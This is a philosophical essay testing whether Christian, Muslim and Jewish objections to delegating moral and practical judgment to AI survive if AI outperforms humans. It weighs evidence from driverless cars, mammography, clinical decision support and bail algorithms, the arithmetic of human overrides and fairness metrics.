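# Whether religious objections to delegation survive AI judgment that outperforms humans

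## What are the religious objections, and which assume that AI judges badly?

Religious objections to delegating judgment to artificial intelligence (AI) are arguments that certain decisions must stay with human beings. Christian and Muslim bodies have published several such objections since 2019, on matters that range from medical treatment to killing in war and the interpretation of religious law. Some of the arguments rest on the faults of AI systems, such as the prejudice they pick up from their data. Others rest on beliefs about people, for example that God will hold a human being, not a machine, to account for what happens, or that people grow in virtue by making hard decisions themselves. Improving AI, for instance by cleaning its data, would weaken the first kind of argument but not the second.

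In an invented case, a parole board hears a thousand applications a year. It releases some people who go on to hurt someone and keeps others in prison who would have hurt no one. A company offers the board an AI system that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, and whose mistakes fall no more heavily on one race than on another. The board has to decide whether and how to use it.

The board has *delegated* the decision if it lets the system's output settle who is released, even if a member signs every order, as long as members routinely sign whatever the output recommends. A member *defers* when she believes that an applicant is safe because the system rated him safe, not because she sees the reasons herself. Either can occur without the other. A board might bind itself to the output to clear a backlog, while one member privately thinks the system is wrong about an applicant. She has delegated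 without deferring. Or she might accept the system's estimate of the risk that a man will reoffend, but vote to release him despite a dangerous rating because he is dying. She has then deferred about the risk without delegating the decision.

The company's claim is an instance of the *outperformance assumption*, the supposition for the sake of argument that an AI judges a class of cases better than the people who now judge them. Part of a parole decision is a forecast, which a statistician can score. The rest is deciding how much risk the neighbours should bear and whether eleven years is enough for what the man did, and there is no agreed way to score those judgments. The weak form of the assumption is that the AI is better only at the forecast, and the strong form is that it is also wiser about the rest.

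Suppose three members of the board vote against the system. The first thinks it will make mistakes the company hasn't noticed, because a file leaves out what a hearing brings out. This is a *performance-based objection*, which rests on AI being inaccurate, biased or unwise. The second accepts the company's figures but thinks the board owes a prisoner the judgment of a person, whatever the quality of the result. This is a *duty-based objection*. The third thinks people become good by judging, and that after ten years of approving whatever the system produces, nobody on the board will know how to judge a case well. This is a *formation-based objection*, which also allows that the system's answers may be right. Another member votes for the system, arguing that whoever or whatever gets better results for prisoners and their possible victims should judge. That member is an *outcome-based critic*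 of the other three.

### Who answers for the decision

The earliest of the main religious texts is about accountability. In April 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission of the Southern Baptist Convention, a large American Protestant denomination, released "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles". It has twelve articles, and about 65 evangelical leaders initially endorsed it, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). In Article 3 the signatories affirm the use of AI "to inform and aid" moral decision-making. They deny that humans can or should cede their accountability "to any form of AI that will ever be created", because God will judge only humanity, for its own actions and for those of its tools.

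The words "will ever be created" show that the signatories did not assume AI would stay weak. In a sentence quoted in Word&Way's *Evangelicals Issue Principles on Benefits, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, they grant that AI "often mimics or exceeds human ability" at processing data and making determinations. A better AI therefore does not refute their position, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

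It is harder to say what the position forbids. Joshua Swamidass, an AI scientist and evangelical Christian, called the statement disappointing in WashU's *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019), an excerpt from his Wall Street Journal column. His example was a self-driving car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and endanger its passengers. If only humans may make moral decisions, the car seems to be illegitimate, and the statement might then block technology that saves lives. Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, quoted and answered this passage in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues*. He reads the signatories as saying only that a human always carries the blame. He argues that engineers who program a car make its decisions ahead of time, and that they are just as responsible for what the car does if they leave those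 decisions to a mass of data.

The two men disagree over the meaning of "responsibility" in Article 3, which says that "Humans alone bear the responsibility for moral decision making". The word could mean that humans must answer for moral decisions or that they must make them. Under the first reading, the parole board may install the system if its members accept the blame for what follows, while under the second they must make the decisions themselves. Bartlett has the stronger case on Article 3, because the surrounding sentences are all about accountability. But the signatories also deny that any technology should "usurp or subvert" the dominion and stewardship that God entrusted to humanity alone, which supports the second reading, since to usurp is to take over someone's role. The statement does not settle which reading is right. David Brenner of the group AI and Faith told Christianity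 Today that the statement was strong in theology but weaker on practical issues, and this ambiguity is a fair example of that weakness.

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note from the Vatican's dicasteries (departments) for doctrine and for culture and education, was approved by Pope Francis in January 2025. It argues that, between a machine and a human being, only the human is a moral agent, who acts freely and accepts the consequences (paragraph 39). Human decision-makers should therefore be responsible for decisions made with AI (44). The note adds that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated" (46).

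That last phrase presupposes that people do delegate and that they remain responsible when they do. So far the dicasteries are close to Bartlett. A parole board that hands its decisions to a machine is still responsible for them. The dicasteries ask for safeguards that fall short of a ban. The algorithms should be trustworthy and transparent, the law should keep institutions accountable, and users should take care not to depend on AI too much.

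### Decisions that people may not hand over

Elsewhere in the note, the dicasteries say that decisions about a patient's treatment "must always remain with the human person and should never be delegated to AI" (74). They reason that responsibility for patients is at the heart of the health professions, and that this responsibility requires doctors and nurses to use all their skill and intelligence in making well-reasoned and ethical choices. They present the ban "as a result" of this requirement.

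The dicasteries say in paragraph 9 that AI can "augment or even supersede" what humans do in fields such as medical diagnosis, so their objection does not assume that AI is bad at medicine. But if they are right about AI, the inference in paragraph 74 from a duty of care to a ban on delegation has a gap. A doctor who uses all her skill may well conclude that the system's judgment of what this patient needs is better than hers. Doctors already reach that conclusion about specialists when they refer patients to them. The inference needs the further premise that the doctor has a duty to decide in person, and not merely to see that the patient gets the best decision available. The dicasteries may believe this, but they do not argue for it in that paragraph.

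They object to autonomous weapons on the grounds that these lack the human capacity for moral judgment, and they quote Francis: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being" (100).

In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and philosopher who advises the Vatican on AI, extends the ban to imprisonment. He calls it "morally unacceptable" to over-delegate critical decisions to superintelligence, by which he means systems built to surpass the faculties that define human beings. He writes that in war, the courts and medicine, taking a life or depriving a person of liberty "must remain a human burden", because handing such acts to a machine strips them of their moral weight.

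Read literally, Benanti's rule covers the parole board's refusals but not its grants, because only a refusal keeps someone locked up. The board could therefore let the system release people automatically, as long as a human made every refusal. An outcome-based critic might be quite happy with that arrangement. Benanti probably would not be, given what he says about over-delegation in general, but over-delegation is a vaguer charge than taking away a person's liberty, and it needs a standard for how much is too much.

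Benanti's essay also opposes developing superintelligence without clear public consent and a broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably. Engineers might someday meet the scientific condition. A similar policy for delegation would be *performance-contingent delegation*, which permits the handover once an AI passes a stated standard. His rule on life and liberty is instead a *bright-line rule*, which applies regardless of the AI's measured performance. Benanti does not explain why he uses different kinds of rules for the two matters.

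Pope Leo XIV has since spoken with more authority than either Benanti or the dicasteries, in the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). It is dated 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labour. An encyclical is a papal letter and belongs to the magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops. The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* points out that it carries more weight than a note from two Vatican departments.

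In paragraph 198, Leo addresses something like the strong form of the outperformance assumption, that machines could tell right from wrong more consistently than people can. He answers that moral judgment is not calculation, and he forbids entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. But he still sees value in building sound judgment into AI, so he is not dismissing the quality of a machine's moral output.

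The strength of this answer depends on what "not calculation" means. Leo might mean that calculation will never reliably produce the right verdict in a moral case, because such cases depend on things that no procedure captures. That would be a prediction about performance, and a critic who accepts it for today's systems can still ask what follows if it turns out to be false. Or he might mean that a correct verdict reached by calculation is not a moral judgment, just as a correct translation produced by luck is not an act of understanding. Better results would not answer that objection, but it leaves open why the prisoner or the patient should prefer a moral judgment to a correct verdict. The second reading fits the paragraph better, since the claim Leo is answering already assumes that the machines are consistent.

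People usually worry about irreversible decisions because they cannot undo a mistake. That is a good reason to give those decisions to whoever makes the fewest mistakes, which by assumption is the AI. A ban on delegating irreversible decisions therefore needs some further reason, perhaps that the gravest acts are the ones for which a person most needs to take responsibility. It is also unclear which decisions count as irreversible. For example, a prisoner who is refused parole can apply again the next year, but he has permanently lost a year.

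Muslim scholars have raised a parallel question about fatwas, which are rulings on points of Islamic law issued by a qualified jurist, or mufti. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists within the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, issued *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) at its Doha session in May 2025. The Academy's *Secretary General Emphasizes Importance of Harnessing AI in Contemporary Fatwa Issuance* (2025) summarizes a talk that its secretary general, Koutoub Moustapha Sano, gave at a workshop in Singapore that June. Sano welcomed AI as a way to speed up research, compile texts and connect legal maxims to new situations. But he held that only qualified scholars may issue fatwas, and that AI lacks the qualifications for *ijtihad*, independent reasoning from the sources of the law, and cannot properly weigh conflicting evidence.

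Scholars qualify to issue fatwas partly through learning and partly through character. *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, an article from the Malaysian university UMK, lists integrity, humility and caution among the requirements, citing the medieval scholars al-Nawawi and al-Ghazali. It holds that AI may enhance the scholar's role but may not replace it. Whether this objection survives more accurate AI depends on why humility is required. If the reason is that humble scholars make fewer errors, an AI that makes even fewer would meet the same need. But a lower error rate would not answer the objection if scholars must be humble because of what it means to speak for God's law.

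### Sorting the reasons

| Kind of objection | Reasons in the texts | Under the outperformance assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-based | Data may carry social prejudice, according to the Vatican note; AI cannot properly weigh conflicting evidence, according to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy | Falls at once |
| Duty-based | Taking life or liberty must remain a human burden, for Benanti; humans alone bear responsibility, for the evangelical signatories | Stands, unless a critic can defeat the duty itself |
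| Formation-based | Users may become overly dependent on AI for their decisions, according to the Vatican note | Stands, and may grow stronger, since people practise less when the machine is good |

The table separates the objections more neatly than the texts do. Paragraph 94 of the Vatican note, which comes closest to the parole case, combines several. Quoting Francis, it urges caution about delegating judgments to algorithms that process data on a person's makeup and past behaviour. The first reason it gives is that prejudice can contaminate the data, an objection that no longer applies if we assume AI outperforms humans. The second is that nobody should use a person's past to deny him the chance to change. Cleaner data does not answer this objection, but the objection also applies to human parole boards, since they read the prisoner's file too. The third is that algorithms must not be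 allowed to exclude "compassion, mercy, forgiveness" and the hope that people can change. A better machine might meet this objection if the worry is that machines would release too few people, but not if mercy has to come from a person.

Sano's sentence can be divided in the same way. The claim that AI cannot weigh conflicting evidence describes a present weakness. The claim that it lacks the qualifications for *ijtihad* may describe the same weakness, or it may mean that AI lacks standing, as an unlicensed lawyer does however well she argues. The Vatican dicasteries write that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" (32), a claim that progress in the next few years could make false. Yet they plainly do not intend their whole case to depend on AI's present limits. In a footnote they consider a future general AI that appears truly intelligent, and say that it would still be only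 "functional in nature".

The bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick noticed the same habit in secular discussion. His example in The Hastings Center's *What Does AI Jesus Teach Us?* is an art installation in a Swiss Catholic church, where a hologram of Jesus, run on ChatGPT and trained on theological texts, answered visitors in a confessional. Critics usually complain that such a system will give bad advice or repeat the biases in its training. Kaebnick accepts these complaints but finds them inadequate, since future models may correct the faults. He also finds the worry that people will lose their skills inadequate, because losing a skill "is not obviously bad if AI is really good at that role".

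That remark helps test formation-based objections. If the board's skill matters only as a backup in case the machine fails, losing it is tolerable once the machine is reliable enough. The objection needs the stronger claim that exercising judgment is good for the person who does it, or part of what it is to live well. Kaebnick accepts something like this. He would hand over purely technical roles such as reading x-rays if the systems became reliable, but he thinks moral rules have authority only if people settle them together, and that human flourishing requires activity as well as contentment. Edward Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas* (June 2026), warns that practical judgment withers when people defer too much, even with an uncritical "human in the loop". He praises Leo for wanting to strengthen each person's "interior freedom", but his argument, like Kaebnick's, doesn't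 depend on theology.

### From "AI has no conscience" to "AI must not decide"

The Christian texts all claim, in some form, that AI has no conscience or is not a moral agent. Even if this is true, it does not follow that AI must not decide anything. Many things without a conscience already settle what happens to people. When a statute fixes a prisoner's release date, for example, nobody needs to exercise conscience on the day of release. One could reply that the legislators used their consciences when they passed the statute. This is Bartlett's point about decisions made ahead of time, and the people who choose and install a parole system can say the same.

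So the argument needs another premise, and that premise determines which kind of objection it is. A natural candidate is that only a being with a conscience can judge well. The objection is then about performance, and the assumption that AI judges better than humans contradicts the premise. Even without that assumption, it is unclear how anyone would know the premise is true. A reader who commented on Benanti's essay observed that even if humans have souls and AIs do not, "that doesn't mean we know what exactly souls *do*", so it is risky to infer from the lack of a soul what a machine will be unable to do. That seems right, since a theologian who is certain that machines have no souls may still be badly wrong about how often machines make mistakes.

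Another candidate premise is that only someone who can bear the blame may decide. But the evangelical signatories and the Vatican dicasteries both insist that human beings remain responsible for what they do through AI. If a person always bears the blame for a delegated decision, the premise gives no reason to forbid delegation. One could try to show that nobody can honestly accept blame for a judgment he did not understand, but that is a further argument and much harder to make.

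Some writers define deciding as something only humans can do. Francis, whom the dicasteries quote in paragraph 46, says that a machine makes a "technical choice", whereas human beings "in their hearts are capable of deciding". If deciding is by definition an act of the heart, machines never decide, and a rule against letting them decide forbids nothing. The parole board still has to choose whether the system's output will settle who is released. The definition of delegation above therefore depends on what the output settles, not on the machine's inner life.

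The most promising premise is that the person judged has a claim on the attention of someone with a conscience, which an AI's accuracy cannot satisfy. The premise needs limits, since hardly anyone thinks a motorist is owed such attention at a traffic light. If the board owes this attention to the prisoner, he can presumably waive it, and he may be eager to once he has seen the error rates. But his consent does not release the board if it owes the attention to God.

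Appeals to human dignity do not by themselves establish who should judge the prisoner. Harcourt points out that people give one another names, treat the dead with solemnity, and regard dementia as a tragedy and not a technical failure. He takes these responses to show that human beings are special to one another, whether or not one accepts the doctrine that God made them in his image. The responses are good reasons to think that the prisoner matters, but an outcome-based critic can accept all this and reply that a man who matters this much should get the decision least likely to be wrong.

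## Does insisting on human judgment cost lives?

Outcome-based critics usually have more people in mind than the prisoner. A parole board's mistakes also fall on the strangers whom a released man goes on to attack, and nobody asked those strangers how they would like the board to decide. With the strangers included, the critics' argument runs like this:

1. Wrong judgments in matters such as driving, diagnosis and parole injure people other than the one who judges.
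2. In some of these matters, an AI makes fewer harmful errors than the people who now judge.
3. So anyone who keeps the human judge there, when the AI is available, exposes people to injuries that the AI would have prevented.
4. Those people did not choose the extra risk.
5. It is wrong to impose an avoidable risk of injury on people who did not choose it, unless some reason is strong enough to justify it to them.
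6. So it is wrong to insist on human judgment in these matters, unless the insistence has a reason that strong.

Believers who object to delegation will say that they have such a reason. But the argument also depends on the factual claim that the AI makes fewer harmful errors, which people can check only for one system and one task at a time. It is also weak against a patient who prefers a human doctor's opinion on her own bad knee, since she takes the risk herself.

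### Driving

Driving is a good place to start because crashes leave records. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by car insurers, examined the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicates and trivial scrapes, keeping the crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. It could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, a robotaxi company, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where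 the sample was small.

The company's own figures cover more miles and show larger reductions. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page counts 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or roughly three such crashes compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes, compared with the institute's 35%. The two numbers cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark because its cars drive more on harder streets. Even so, the gap is a reason to be more confident that Waymo's cars reduce crashes than about the size of the reduction.

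Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. So a believer can't easily answer the critic by proposing that humans keep driving but in better cars.

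These comparisons use an average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. A careful, sober person who insists on driving herself may be much safer than the benchmark, and none of these studies compares the robotaxi with a driver like her. The cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways.

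Other driverless systems perform far worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. The claim that AI drives better than people therefore applies only to one company's cars in a handful of American cities.

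### Medicine

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the AI marks suspicious spots for a doctor to examine. The largest breast-screening trial took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports on 105,934 women whom the trial randomly assigned to normal reading or reading with AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and it marked suspicious areas.

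Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and cleared healthy women equally often. There were 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand without it. These are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. Chance could explain that difference, and the trial was designed only to show that AI was no worse. Readers supported by AI also had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

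A clinic that insists on two human readers for every scan therefore probably misses cancers it could have caught. But the trial does not support removing the radiologists, because at least one radiologist read each scan. These results also do not show how many women lived longer.

A trial in Kenya shows why that last gap matters. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to use a record system with or without advice from a large language model (LLM). Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. Reviewers found that officers who had the advice more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. An earlier study of the same tool at the same chain of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13%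 fewer treatment errors. Yet in the trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured the AI but was still compatible with no effect.

One likely explanation is that about 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, so better decisions could prevent few failures. The critic's argument still depends on there being fewer injuries, which a study showing fewer errors on paper has not yet demonstrated.

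### Bail

The best-known evidence from the courts comes from an older paper, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared bail judges with a machine-learning model that predicted which defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But because cases went to judges at random and some judges were more lenient than others, the researchers could use the people whom lenient judges released as evidence about the people whom stricter judges jailed.

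*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that in simulation the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They put too much weight on the current charge, so they tended to release dangerous defendants who faced minor charges and jail harmless ones who faced serious charges.

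"Crime" here mostly meant failing to turn up in court, which kills nobody. The result also came from a simulation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses the first randomized trial in real courtrooms, which gave judges the scores of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in some cases and withheld them in others. Judges followed the tool's recommendations about 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine*, and made about as many errors as judges without it. The tool by itself did worse than the judges. It was harsher and more often wrongly rated people as dangerous. Replacing the judges with it would have jailed or burdened more people for no gain.

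### What happens when people can overrule the AI

Many institutions will want a compromise in which the AI recommends and a person makes the final decision. This can be less safe than relying on the AI alone, because the person may overrule correct recommendations as well as catch mistakes.

Suppose that people make 5,000 errors in 100,000 yes-or-no decisions, and that an AI makes 3,000. Reviewers override 2,300 of the AI's decisions, which corrects 800 errors but turns 1,500 correct decisions into errors. The AI with review therefore makes 3,000 − 800 + 1,500 = 3,700 errors.

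These reviewers are very good at spotting the AI's errors. The AI is wrong in 3% of cases, so random overrides would be right 3% of the time, while theirs are right 35% of the time. Their overrides still make things worse, because overriding a yes-or-no output reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. If they had overruled the AI only in the 1,000 cases where they felt surest, and had been right in 600, the total number of errors would have fallen to 2,800, which is better than the AI alone.

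Real judges often do worse than the invented reviewers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in an American city who could overrule an algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The defendants the judges released had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number to release. After hearing that a defendant had committed a violent felony while on release, the weaker judges became harsher towards the unrelated defendants who came next.

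The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail. So human review can save people from harm, but only if the reviewers are better than the algorithm. The two groups of judges had similar experience and politics, so a court would need to measure each judge's performance to tell them apart.

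The pattern extends beyond bail. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. It did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but improved on the person alone when the person was better. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. With photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI.

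Those experiments ended in 2023, and both the AI systems and their users have changed since, but a newer medical study gives a similar result. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 American physicians to write treatment plans for difficult written cases. Access to a strong chatbot improved the plans, but the physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone, largely because they left out some of the chatbot's good suggestions. If they had added every suggestion, they would have outscored the chatbot. In the Kenyan trial, too, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised a serious warning. The panel found the advice mostly or definitely sound in 92% of them, but thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow it was justified in only 28%.

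How many errors a believer causes by insisting on human judgment depends on whether she wants to ban the AI or have a person review it. In the invented example, a ban leads to 2,000 extra errors and review leads to 700, so review still means 1,300 fewer errors than people make today. She has a reason to choose reviewers carefully and to restrict when they may overrule the AI, and a much stronger reason not to ban it.

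The example also treats all errors as equal. If the 800 errors that reviewers fix would mostly have caused deaths, and the 1,500 that they add mostly cause delays, review is well worth having. Before a hospital drops its reviewers, it needs to know what kinds of errors they catch.

### Fairer by which measure?

In the parole case, the company also promised that its system's mistakes would fall no more heavily on one race than on another. That promise can mean several things, and a system usually can't deliver all of them at once.

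Suppose the system labels each prisoner dangerous or safe. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless prisoners whom it labels dangerous. Its *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of dangerous prisoners whom it labels safe. Its *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of those it labels dangerous who really are. Write *p* for the base rate, the share of a group who would reoffend. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), showed that these quantities are tied together:

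FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting the people labeled dangerous. The system correctly gives that label to a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct label, it gives (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the share of the group wrongly labeled dangerous by the share who are harmless, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 prisoners, and half of the first group and a fifth of the second would reoffend. Both groups have a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3.

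| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled dangerous | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly labelled dangerous | 150 | 60 |
| Harmless prisoners | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.075 |

The label "dangerous" is equally reliable in both groups, and the system misses the same share of dangerous men in each. Yet a harmless man in the first group is four times as likely to be wrongly kept in prison. If the company instead set the false positive rate at 15% in both groups and still missed the same share of dangerous men, the label would be right for about 82% of the men who received it in the first group and 54% in the second. The label could be equally reliable and the error rates equal only if both groups had the same share of dangerous men or the predictions were perfect.

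The formula applies to human boards too, so it gives no special reason to keep them. But it does show that "the AI is fairer" is incomplete without specifying which errors matter most and to whom. Kleinberg's model reduced racial disparities in who went to jail, which is a real gain, but a prisoner might care more about his chance of being kept in jail when he is harmless. A more accurate forecast will not settle which of these the board should equalize. The base rates may also mislead, since records of reoffending are usually records of arrests, and the police may watch one group more closely than another.

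### Saving life in religious law

The critic's case can also come from within religion. In Jewish law, *pikuach nefesh*, the duty to save life, overrides every other commandment except the prohibitions on idolatry, murder and certain sexual offences. The Talmud derives this duty from the verse in Leviticus that says a person shall live by the commandments, which the rabbis took to mean that he shouldn't die by them. A Jew must break the Sabbath to save someone, even when the danger is uncertain.

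A rule that a doctor must reach her own diagnosis is not on that list. Even if God commands it, pikuach nefesh seems to set it aside when following it would endanger the patient. The critic does not need conclusive evidence of danger, since a possible danger is enough.

The Talmud's rule about eating on the fast of Yom Kippur limits this conclusion. A sick man must be fed if either he or a physician says that he needs to eat, even if the other disagrees. The opinion that life is in danger prevails. Applied to a scan, this rule would have a doctor act on the AI's warning, and also on her own worry when the AI finds nothing. It does not authorize her to rely on the AI's negative result, which full delegation would require her to do.

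Who is in danger also matters. In the eighteenth century, Rabbi Yechezkel Landau of Prague ruled that doctors could perform an autopsy only if a patient at hand stood to benefit, not merely to learn something that might help future patients. A sick woman in a clinic clearly meets that condition. The rule is harder to apply to pedestrians whom driverless cars might save next year, though anyone who lives beside a dangerous road might reasonably say that the danger is already at hand.

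Muslim jurists discuss similar questions under the heading of *maslaha*, or public benefit. The medieval scholar al-Ghazali explained maslaha as the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property, but he was cautious about using it without support from a text. In one of his examples, an enemy army advances behind Muslim captives. The defenders may shoot, even though this will kill innocent captives, if the enemy would otherwise certainly overrun and kill the whole community. But people in a sinking boat may not throw one passenger overboard to save the rest, because a boatload is not the whole community. The fourteenth-century jurist Najm al-Din al-Tufi went much further, letting public benefit override texts in worldly dealings, though not in worship. Most jurists did not follow him.

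Al-Ghazali's strict conditions apply to acts that the law would otherwise forbid, such as killing an innocent man. No text in Islamic law reserves driving or reading mammograms for humans, so a Muslim who favours using a machine for those tasks needs only evidence that it is safer, not a legal exception. Issuing fatwas is different because jurists do think the law sets qualifications for it, but a mistaken fatwa rarely leads to a death.

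Christians can turn to the Gospel of Mark, where Jesus defends his hungry disciples for plucking grain on the day of rest, saying, "The Sabbath was made for man, not man for the Sabbath." In the next chapter he asks whether it is lawful on the Sabbath to save life or to kill, and then heals a man's withered hand, though the man could presumably have waited a day. A critic might say that the rule requiring human judgment also exists for people's sake, and that a church which defends it while people die puts the rule above the people it is meant to serve. A Catholic could answer that human judgment is one of the goods the rule protects, as the Sabbath protects rest. That answer is fair when someone is giving up a benefit of her own, but it is harder to give to the family of a cyclist who was killed.

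### Doing harm and allowing it

Many religious and secular moralists think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. If an objector declines to use an AI that would have prevented an injury, she could use this distinction to argue that it doesn't follow that she wronged the injured person, because she allowed the injury but did not cause it.

The same tradition that teaches pikuach nefesh gives her some support. Early rabbinic texts describe bandits who threaten to kill a whole group of travellers unless they hand over one of their number. Unless the bandits have named a particular person, the travellers must refuse, even though handing someone over would save the rest.

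Switching to an AI can look uncomfortably similar. In the invented example, the AI's 3,000 errors need not all be among the 5,000 that people make. If 1,000 cases would go wrong either way, the switch spares 4,000 people and harms 2,000 who would have been safe under human judges. Those 2,000 have a complaint, and pointing out that fewer people are harmed overall does not answer it.

But a hospital that switches to a better AI doesn't pick a victim and deliver him to his killers, as the travellers do. Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, the twentieth-century rabbi known as the Chazon Ish, considered a closer case, in which a man can deflect an arrow flying towards many people so that it hits only one. Karelitz suggested that this might be allowed, because deflecting the arrow is an act of rescue, whereas handing someone over is an act of cruelty, but he did not settle the matter. The case for the hospital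 is stronger than the case for the man with the arrow, because no patient knows before the switch whether she will be among the 4,000 or the 2,000. Everyone has a reason to want the switch if it lowers everyone's risk. But a group whose risk rises while the average falls does not have that reason, so anyone promising fairness has to specify which errors the promise covers.

The distinction between causing and allowing harm also fails to defend the people most open to the critic's charge. A man who insists on driving himself and runs over a cyclist has caused her death, not merely allowed it. A parole board that wrongly keeps a man in prison is holding him there, whether or not it used a computer. A reviewer who overturns a correct diagnosis harms the patient by acting, and in the invented example reviewers do this 1,500 times to rescue 800 people. A legislature that bans a safer car prevents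 other people from protecting themselves, which is closer to blocking an ambulance than to failing to call one.

A doctor who relies on her own judgment and misses something can more plausibly say that she only allowed the harm, but this excuse is weak because she has taken on a duty to treat the patient. Most medical failures are omissions like hers. In Wu and colleagues' tests of AI systems, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A plan to do nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases, a higher rate than for any AI they tested.

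### Wrongs that do not show up as errors

A more promising reply is that a correct decision can still wrong someone. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organizers sue a spectator at random, and their only evidence is that he is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in. A court that ruled against every spectator would be right more often than wrong. Most people still think it would treat each of them unjustly, because it never looked into what he himself had done.

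The objector can say that a prisoner has the same complaint if an AI refuses him release because he resembles other prisoners, however good the forecast. If so, the argument from saved lives leaves out something that matters, though less in some fields than in others. The critic's evidence is strongest in fields such as driving and mammography, where the religious objection has least force. Hardly anyone believes that a pedestrian has a right to a human driver, and a woman having a mammogram mainly wants any cancer found. The claim to a human judge is most plausible in the courts, and in decisions like those the encyclical withholds from machines because they are irreversible. But the evidence that AI does better in the courts is mixed, and much of it concerns missed court dates.

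Suppose AI comes to outperform people in the courts, as in the invented example, where people make 50 errors per thousand decisions, the AI makes 30, and the AI with human review makes 37. An objector who requires review is then asking the public to accept seven extra errors per thousand. If she thinks some number of extra errors would be too many, her objection depends on the AI's performance after all, although only at the extremes. If she would accept any number, she needs to be able to say so to the people attacked by a man who was wrongly released.

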